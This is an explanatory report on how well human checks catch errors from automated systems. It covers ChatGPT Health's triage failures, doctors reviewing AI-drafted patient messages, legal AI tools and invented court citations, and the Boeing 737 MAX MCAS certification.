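The 52% figure comes from only two patients, one with asthma and one with ketoacidosis, each described in two versions. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. A referee of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper objected, in the reports published with it, that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations barely change its answers. Including the textbook emergencies would lower the error rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. The results are more informative case by case. Of six emergencies, ChatGPT Health nearly always underrated one, sometimes underrated another and handled four correctly.

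The 52% is also hard to compare with figures for other tools, which usually cover patients at every level of urgency. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that AI tools underrated the urgency of between 2% and 17.2% of cases. ChatGPT Health underrated 9% of all the clear-cut cases in the Mount Sinai test.

Another referee doubted that people in an emergency would consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that HealthBench itself tests emergency referrals and that ChatGPT Health is available at all hours. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) supports their reply, reporting that 7 in 10 health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States happen outside clinic hours, when a user may have no doctor to call.

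A better objection concerns the required answer format. The messages required ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. No letter stood for "see a doctor today", which falls between the options of going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave the same 60 cases, without the variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had a language model rewrite the cases as a patient might word them, and a physician checked the rewrites. For the four written emergencies, the share of responses that recommended less urgent care than the emergency department was as follows:

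| | Answer is one letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

The free-text answers did worse partly because of the scoring. When the cases were in the patient's wording, every free-text answer that fell short was scored as "within 24–48 hours", but many of these answers advised same-day care, and a trip to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. Of all the free-text answers to the rewritten cases, 60% gave advice that depended on information the model didn't yet have. In real use, the patient could reply and the model could change its advice.

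The format matters a great deal, but these results don't show that the Mount Sinai test was unfairly harsh, since the models scored worse when they could answer freely. An earlier version of the same paper argued that natural conversation improves triage, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that as a general claim after running the original cases.

Their results also reproduce part of the original finding. When the asthma patient reported only symptoms, most responses in all four formats recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. The remaining disagreement is about whether that is a mistake. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for such a patient. One physician on the second team thought less urgent advice was also defensible, because the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

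The ketoacidosis failure is harder to settle. All six models chose the emergency department when they had to answer the original message by choosing a letter. But ChatGPT Health had also answered that message correctly, and its errors came in variations of the message that the second team did not test.

OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. It added that it continually updates the model.

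### Changes since January

Ramaswamy and colleagues say ChatGPT Health had reached millions of users, while OpenAI says it first opened the product to a limited group from a waiting list. If OpenAI is right, outsiders found these faults after release but before most of the public had access.

In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a new model for free users. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses. They found that the new model less often missed warning signs or failed to refer people to care than older models did, or than other physicians who answered the same kinds of questions. OpenAI does not say whether the Mount Sinai test prompted any of this work.

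On 23 July OpenAI began offering the health features to all adult users in the United States. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians "extensively tested" this version before release. OpenAI also stopped requiring users to visit a separate space, because more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. Two years of doctors' feedback on answers had not prevented this design mistake, which OpenAI discovered from usage records within months.

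Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, as saying that the latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should and avoid unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time. Both figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and depend on which cases those include. If 8 of 1,000 emergencies in an evaluation were slowly worsening asthma attacks, a model could get all eight wrong and still score 99.2%.

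No published study appears to have repeated the Mount Sinai test on the July version, but outsiders have tested newer ChatGPT models on other questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions about breathing problems. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 cases that called for one. These results don't measure how much ChatGPT Health has improved, because the cases and scoring differ from the January test. They are still a reason not to take the 99% as a general error rate.

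SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI the day before the July release. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. According to Fierce Healthcare, he wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. The alleged events took place in 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed, so even if a court accepts his account, it won't show what the doctors who worked on that product missed.

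### Whether the earlier doctors could have found the failures

OpenAI's physicians had the medical knowledge to find these failures. The Mount Sinai team used the ordinary website and collected its main results in three days. Finding the asthma failure did not require many tests. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of that case in 28 of 32 responses, so a doctor who tried it twice would have had about a 98% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

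To catch this failure before launch, a doctor would have had to think of testing a slowly worsening asthma attack, and then judge the advice to be wrong. OpenAI's physicians may not have tried such a case, and only then would more varied test cases help. They may also have seen similar advice and found it acceptable, as the physician on Fraile Navarro's team did, in which case doctors need to agree on a standard. Or they may have reported it and OpenAI launched anyway, in which case doctors need more say over the launch.

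The missing banners are a different kind of failure because the banner is a part of the product outside the reply. A physician who rated only the text of replies would not have noticed that the banner was missing. In the case of the 27-year-old, the Mount Sinai physicians found the text acceptable with or without blood results. But ChatGPT Health's main new feature let people connect their medical records, so anyone testing the finished product had good reason to try a distressed patient's message alongside normal blood results.

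OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing records from before 7 January that show which cases physicians tried on the launch version, how they rated the replies, and what changed as a result. The records would also show any problems physicians fixed before launch, which outsiders cannot see now. ChatGPT Health may have handled strokes and anaphylaxis well because physicians had corrected earlier models, or because textbook emergencies are common in training text. Testing the same model on the Mount Sinai cases, with and without training on the physicians' feedback, would help separate these explanations.

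Outsiders can do part of this analysis because HealthBench is public. They could search its 5,000 conversations for a patient whose asthma has only partly responded to an inhaler, and read the rubric. If a doctor's visit within a day or two is acceptable under the rubric, the two groups of doctors disagreed about the right advice. If only the emergency department is acceptable, OpenAI's physicians had already written down the correct answer, and the next step is to check whether the model failed that item before launch.

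## Doctors and lawyers checking AI output in daily work

In hospitals and law firms, a professional normally reads an AI system's output before it reaches a patient or a court, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT Health about a blood test often has nobody to check the answer. The professional's check comes after any design work and testing, and vendors often rely on it to catch the remaining errors. An experiment with planted errors and a growing number of court filings that cite invented cases show how this check can fail.

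### Planted errors in messages to patients

Many American doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would correct mistakes in these drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with draft replies. Four of the drafts contained an error, either a factual mistake or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors were gone.

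epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each of four errors in AI-drafted messages, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. No more than five doctors can have caught all four, since at least one error got past 15 of them. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so in many of the other failures they edited the draft but didn't fix the error.

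This is one of the few catch rates in the field with a known denominator, because the researchers knew which drafts were wrong. The study was small, with only four errors and doctors from a single hospital system. Doctors who know the patient might catch more errors. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, and doctors may become less watchful when a system makes fewer mistakes.

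The doctors didn't seem to realise how much they were missing. Three quarters of them considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They compared the real replies with drafts from six AI models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing, which in some cases could add to a doctor's work. If so, some of the time doctors save with these tools probably comes from checking too little.

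### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own check. It can lead a doctor to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A fluent draft makes both mistakes easier. Writing a reply from scratch forces a doctor to think about what the patient needs to know, but a doctor can approve a draft without doing this, which makes omissions particularly hard to notice.

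People who see many needless warnings start to dismiss them all, including the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since the alert may concern two drugs that the patient has taken together for years without trouble. But if one alert in 20 mattered, a doctor who dismissed them all would be right 95% of the time and still miss every real danger.

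Alerts can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that prescribing improved in 58. The proportion was lower in the randomised trials, at 8 of 13, and most of the studies had weaknesses in quality.

Making an alert harder to ignore can cause new problems. In one trial that Bell and colleagues reviewed, an alert made it very difficult to prescribe the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. The alert delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it and led some clinicians to stop warfarin by accident. The researchers ended the trial early, although these events did not lead to worse outcomes.

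Designers can reduce alert fatigue by showing fewer alerts, but clinicians may then assume that a prescription without an alert is safe. They could make the same mistake with AI Consult's green tick, which didn't rule out an error.

### The argument over the clinician as final safeguard

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this policy shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. The policy assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and also detect errors in complex systems whose workings they can't see.

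One example is an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts this result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrules it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. They may also be liable if the tool is right. The doctor therefore has good reason to accept the tool's result even when confident that it is wrong. This is a different problem from automation bias, and training doctors to be more sceptical wouldn't solve it.

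There is also a good case for keeping the check, which is often the only one that can protect a particular patient from a particular error. The clinician may have information that the software lacks. In the Nigerian study, for example, physicians who had examined the patients judged the AI's changes quite differently from physicians who had read the records. An unreliable check also still stops some errors. If an AI tool makes a serious mistake in 5% of its drafts and doctors catch 30% of those mistakes, 35 of every 1,000 patients get a bad message instead of 50.

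Both sides could accept that calculation. They disagree about what developers and hospitals do once the check is in place. If the developer counts on doctors to catch mistakes and releases a tool with an 8% error rate, 56 patients in 1,000 still get a bad message, compared with 50 from a 5% tool with no check. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' argument is strongest against using the clinician's approval to justify less testing, and weaker as a reason to remove the clinician.

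### What corrections to AI notes can reveal

An AI scribe drafts the notes of a doctor's appointment, and the doctor corrects them. Each correction fixes one note, but if the hospital collects the corrections, it can also find out what the scribe tends to get wrong.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe how a hospital can use clinicians' reports about an AI scribe, drawing on their earlier study of a hospital system that used one. Clinicians submit comments along with the scribe's text and their edits. The hospital looks for patterns in these reports, then tells the company that makes the scribe about them and gives its own staff guidance on using it. One example they give is a scribe that tends to make errors when patients must take medicines on a schedule.

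A single doctor's correction of AI output could reflect a fluke, but twenty from different doctors suggest a fault that the developer can fix and other users can watch for. Users mostly reported faulty hospital alerts without any organised system for collecting the reports. Dai and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, such systems for AI are not yet in mainstream use. Most of what clinicians learn by correcting AI output is therefore probably lost.

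Clinicians can report only the errors they notice. If they miss two thirds of the errors in a draft, those errors won't appear in their reports, and the hospital would need to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the appointments to find them.

### A test of legal research tools

Lawyers have an advantage over doctors when they check an AI's work, because they can usually look up the answer. If a tool claims that a court decided something, a lawyer can read the court's opinion in a database. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw) dominate legal research in the United States, and both sell AI tools that draw on their own databases. These tools search for relevant documents and give them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis advertised that this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, produced "100% hallucination-free linked legal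 citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools in the spring of 2024. They registered 202 questions before running them, so that they could not pick out the ones that went badly:

- 80 general questions about the law, including some from bar exam practice papers
- 70 questions about recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions
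- 30 questions about simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel

Three graders with legal expertise marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete. Another grader, who had only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time (kappa 0.77). The physicians who rated visits in the first AI Consult study agreed far less, perhaps because they couldn't look up what was wrong with the patient.

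| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, working without a legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal tools hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI's low rate is misleading because it often gave no complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong nearly half the time.

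Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI, for instance, described *Arturo D.*, a California decision about vehicle searches, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. The link works and the case exists, so a lawyer would have to read the opinion to discover the problem. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court ruled in *Robers*.

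Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) points out that if lawyers have to verify every claim and citation, they lose much of the efficiency they bought an AI tool for. The law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without developing firm measures of the time saved, because checking the output was so laborious.

### What the vendors' lawyers had already found

Lawyers had helped develop all of these products. More than 650 attorney editors created and curated the material behind Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its legal experts had rated hundreds of thousands of sample answers, which the company used to tune its model. In Thomson Reuters' reply to the study, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said that the company tested AI-Assisted Research before and after release by having two lawyers grade each answer to hundreds of real research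 questions, with a more senior lawyer settling disagreements.

Dahn put the tool's accuracy at about 90%, compared with 42% in the outside test. He suggested that the researchers had used types of question that customers rarely ask. This could explain part of the gap, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. The two groups may also have counted errors differently, but nobody outside Thomson Reuters can tell because the company did not publish its questions and grades.

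LexisNexis also said that its own data showed a much lower hallucination rate. In Artificial Lawyer's *AL Interview With Jeff Pfeifer* (2024), Pfeifer, its chief product officer, questioned whether questions designed to confuse the system give a realistic picture of legal research. But the false-premise questions made up only 11% of the test and had the highest accuracy of the four types, so leaving them out would probably have made the results look worse.

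Even by Thomson Reuters' own figure, about one answer in ten was wrong, and the company knew this before release. Dahn writes that customers who tried the tool early found inaccuracies but were still enthusiastic. The company released it with a notice that it could make mistakes and advised customers to use it alongside other research. So the lawyers involved in development had found that the tool made errors, and the company left users to catch the rest. Magesh and colleagues' main contribution was to give those users an independent estimate of how many errors there might be.

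Getting that estimate was difficult. The only Thomson Reuters product tested in the first version of the study was Ask Practical Law AI, and the company said the researchers should have tested AI-Assisted Research instead. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to it and the company had refused, as Lerner reported in Law360 Pulse.

No one appears to have published a retest of the same products. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since released new ones, so the 2024 percentages are a poor guide to current tools. Errors still occur. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a lawyer prepared briefs with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. The cases cited were all real, but a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in the briefs. In October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted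 taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

For general chatbots, *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Both models are now old, and the comparison doesn't show how often current ones invent citations.

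### Who catches invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, now keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Many of the people responsible were not lawyers. In April 2026, one tracker listed 1,345 incidents involving 803 people representing themselves, 509 attorneys and 16 judges, according to an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. People who represent themselves usually can't get into commercial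 legal databases and often don't know that AI invents cases, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), so there is hardly any check on the output when they use it.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases in which opposing counsel, the court or both had found AI fabrications in lawyers' filings. About 90% of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing counsel often spot the fabrications and that judges sometimes do. The published counts do not show how many each group caught.

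These records omit almost all the errors that lawyers catch before filing. If a lawyer looks up a citation, finds that the case doesn't exist and deletes it, no court decision will mention it. The database therefore can't show what share of invented cases lawyers catch. It also omits invented cases that nobody has noticed.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure case in which the lender's lawyers discovered that six cases cited in the borrower's brief did not exist. The borrower's lawyer blamed formatting errors and then cited more fictitious cases. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

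Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to find such mistakes, but they can miss them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, they apparently learned of the fabricated citations only when the court demanded an explanation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) recounts that the court refused to make the other lawyer pay them a penalty, partly because they had not alerted it to the citations. In another New York appeal, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for oral argument, along with ten others that the brief had misrepresented. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that one of the judges asked the opposing lawyer why he hadn't pointed this out.

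The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explains that many citations support minor points that nobody disputes, so a lawyer has little reason to look them up. Software can check citations in bulk, but someone has to examine each apparent error, and the client pays for that time.

Catching an AI error may not lead to a proper correction. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations, and the next day filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, cites a New York case to show that lawyers don't always tell the court about errors their opponents have pointed out to them.

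New cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, though cases that come to light later could raise the recent figures. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

Invented cases are also the easiest errors to eliminate. Software can look up whether a case exists, and Lexis+ AI already leaves a citation without a link when it can't find the case in its database. *Is this Citation on Point?* warns that such tools miss citations to real cases that don't support the claim. Invented cases could therefore almost disappear while errors like those in *Farris* continue. The court in *Farris* said that lawyers remain responsible for these errors, and that leaving the supervision of AI-generated work to "staff" isn't enough.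 American courts are insisting on a final human check, whereas Toro-Tobon and colleagues want medicine to depend on it less.

### When the system is more accurate than the person checking it

A lawyer can catch a false claim about a case by reading the case, but a doctor checking an AI diagnosis often has only their own judgment to compare it with, and the AI's may be better. In October 2026, Microsoft AI published results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

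Suppose one of these physicians checks the system's diagnoses in 100 of the very hard cases, and that the two make their mistakes independently. They would be right as follows:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 30 cases | 53 cases |
| **System wrong** | 6 cases | 11 cases |

If the physician overrules the system whenever they disagree, accuracy drops from 83% to 36%. If the physician always defers, accuracy stays at 83% and the check achieves nothing. To improve on the system, the physician must overrule it in more cases where that helps, of which there are 6, than cases where it does harm, of which there are 53. The physician's confidence in their own diagnosis is enough only if it is a good guide to which of the two is right. The same cases are also likely to be hard for both, which would leave fewer than 6 where overruling helps.

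Checking can be easier than diagnosing, though. A physician who would never have considered a rare disease may still be able to order the test that confirms it, or notice that the system's explanation depends on a symptom the patient doesn't have. Simulated cases reveal little about how often a system relies on wrong information like this, because in a real clinic someone has to collect the information and enter it correctly. Clinicians can add the most by checking these facts, even when the system is better at reasoning from them.

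A reviewer who looks back over many cases can find a system's faults without being better than the system at diagnosis. The Michigan researchers found faults in Epic's sepsis model by seeing which patients had developed sepsis. In the thyroid example, a biopsy could show whether the endocrinologist or the AI tool was right. A hospital could biopsy a sample of the nodules on which its doctors and the tool disagreed to learn how often each was right, but some patients would then have a biopsy for a harmless cyst.

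## Boeing's MCAS: a test pilot's warning that did not reach the regulator

Boeing also relied on practitioners to catch its software's mistakes within seconds. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false sensor reading led flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. In a simulator six years before the first crash, a Boeing test pilot had failed to stop MCAS in time.

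The fullest account of that test is in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff compiled the report without Republican staff, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*. The report's judgements are harsh, but they rest largely on internal emails and documents that it quotes at length.

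### How one sensor could push the nose down

In 2011 Boeing chose to fit larger, more efficient engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high. If this angle gets too high, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires a test in a steep turn, and during it pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled back, when the resistance should have been smooth.

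Boeing added MCAS to correct this handling. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft has an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If that sensor failed, the following could happen:

1. The sensor reports a dangerously high angle while the aircraft is climbing normally.
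2. MCAS moves the stabiliser, and the nose drops.
3. The pilots pull back on the column and use a switch to return the stabiliser to its earlier position.
4. The sensor still reports a high angle, so MCAS moves the stabiliser again.

Pilots could end this cycle with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, but they had to act quickly. Accident investigators later found in a simulator that the control column was too heavy to move after two activations that nobody countered.

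Under FAA guidance, the failure of one component should never cause a catastrophe, which normally means the loss of the aircraft. Boeing could use a single sensor for MCAS because it rated an unwanted activation as only "major", two levels below catastrophic. It chose that rating partly because it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

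Boeing had good reason to expect sensor failures. The sensors sit on the outside of the aircraft, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them, and the House committee cites a count of at least 140 cases of damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. Boeing had also already put a safer version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it just by pulling back on the stick.

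### The 2012 simulator test

On 1 November 2012 a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions. The pilots had faced a runaway stabiliser, which moves without a pilot's command, during a steep turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other had less help and took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches, which was too late to stop the aircraft gaining too much speed. That pilot found the condition "catastrophic".

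The engineer asked whether pilots who knew the system and had trained on it would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would be too slow and raise the rating to catastrophic. The faster pilot replied that more analysis was needed, Aviation Week reports. No larger test appears to have followed.

Two pilots are too few to show how often crews would fail, but the result was a good reason to doubt the four-second assumption. If only 1 in 100 pilots reacted too slowly, a test of two would have about a 2% chance of including one. The steep turn was harder than ordinary flying, which may have slowed the pilot down. But the test was too easy in another way, because a failed angle sensor also sets off stall warnings and produces false speed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing's simulator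 tests had not examined how all these alerts together would affect pilots.

Boeing took the four-second figure from FAA guidance. After the crashes, an international panel of aviation authorities looked for studies supporting this guidance and found none.

### Who knew about the result

The FAA delegates part of the certification of a new aircraft to some of the manufacturer's employees, who approve work on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed to represent the agency, but they still work for the manufacturer.

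Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing staff recorded the slow response in six updated versions of MCAS's internal requirements, with almost the same wording each time. They wrote that a typical reaction took about four seconds and that a reaction of more than ten seconds made the failure catastrophic. The House committee describes only two pilots, so it is unclear why Boeing considered the faster pilot typical. Boeing issued the last version in June 2018, a year after airlines began flying the MAX.

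At least four employees authorised to act for the FAA wrote, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the result. Boeing could find no record of sharing the documents and said it had no obligation to do so.

Senior managers at Boeing didn't know about the result either. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he first heard of it in 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee. When he approved MCAS, he also didn't know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

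Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, and Southwest had ordered 200. In 2013 staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more scrutiny and training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a Boeing survey three years later, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. This helps explain why nobody told the FAA about the 2012 result, though it doesn't prove that anyone deliberately hid it.

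Teal played down the test. He told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, said similarly that the agency had known an MCAS failure could look like a runaway stabiliser, which pilots are trained to handle. The committee replied that both men had missed the point, because a trained pilot had tried to intervene and failed.

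The committee has the better argument, because the test was evidence about whether pilots would act in time, and Boeing's case for a single sensor depended on their doing so. Nobody disputed what would happen if they did nothing. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to CBS News.

### A more powerful MCAS

Boeing's test pilots also prompted the change that made MCAS more dangerous. They found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. It also let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. The original version had activated only when there was both a high angle of attack and a strong G-force, such as in a tight turn. When Boeing later described the final version to airlines, it mentioned only one trigger, an angle of attack above a threshold that depended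 on speed and altitude. A false angle reading could now activate MCAS in an ordinary climb.

Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed. It told the committee that it had informed regulators about the wider range of speeds and that FAA staff had seen the new version working on test flights. But the international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the change.

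Boeing staff raised several other concerns before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

| Date | Who raised it | Concern | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | An engineer authorised to act for the FAA | Whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | A test pilot | MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser | A small software change, with no further flight tests |
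| June 2016 | The same engineer | What would happen if the angle reading was wrong | A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down |
| June 2016 | Another engineer | Whether repeated activation was a safety problem | A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position |

Attendees at a meeting that month concluded that a false angle reading did not require a redesign. According to the House committee, Boeing's test pilots were prominent among those who discounted the first engineer's concerns. Boeing said its experts and pilots had judged that a crew could manage repeated activations with familiar techniques. Practitioners were therefore on both sides of the argument. Test pilots are unusually skilled, so they may have overestimated how well an airline crew would cope with a fault it had never heard of.

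### What airline pilots could find

On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flying. The committee could not establish whether he knew about the redesign, but the FAA officials who agreed to his request did not know about it.

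Airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017. For the next 17 months, most pilots had no way of knowing that MCAS existed. MCAS was meant to act only near a stall, so they were unlikely to encounter it on a normal flight. If a sensor failed, they could see the stabiliser moving but couldn't know why or report the software responsible.

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and the plane landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser's movements or the switches. The next day, MCAS activated more than 20 times while a different crew was flying the same aircraft, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

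Boeing had found a related fault a year earlier and kept it from its customers. An alert was supposed to appear when the two angle sensors disagreed, but in August 2017 Boeing reported to its software supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. Staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. With a working alert, mechanics might have found the faulty sensor before the fatal flight.

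### After the first crash, and after the second

Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing suspected that MCAS had played a part. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. Officials had removed a reference to MCAS from the draft because they thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after many had asked for information.

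Boeing officials met the union for American Airlines pilots on 27 November. They denied that MCAS had a single point of failure, arguing that the trained pilot was part of the system. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft.

In December FAA staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

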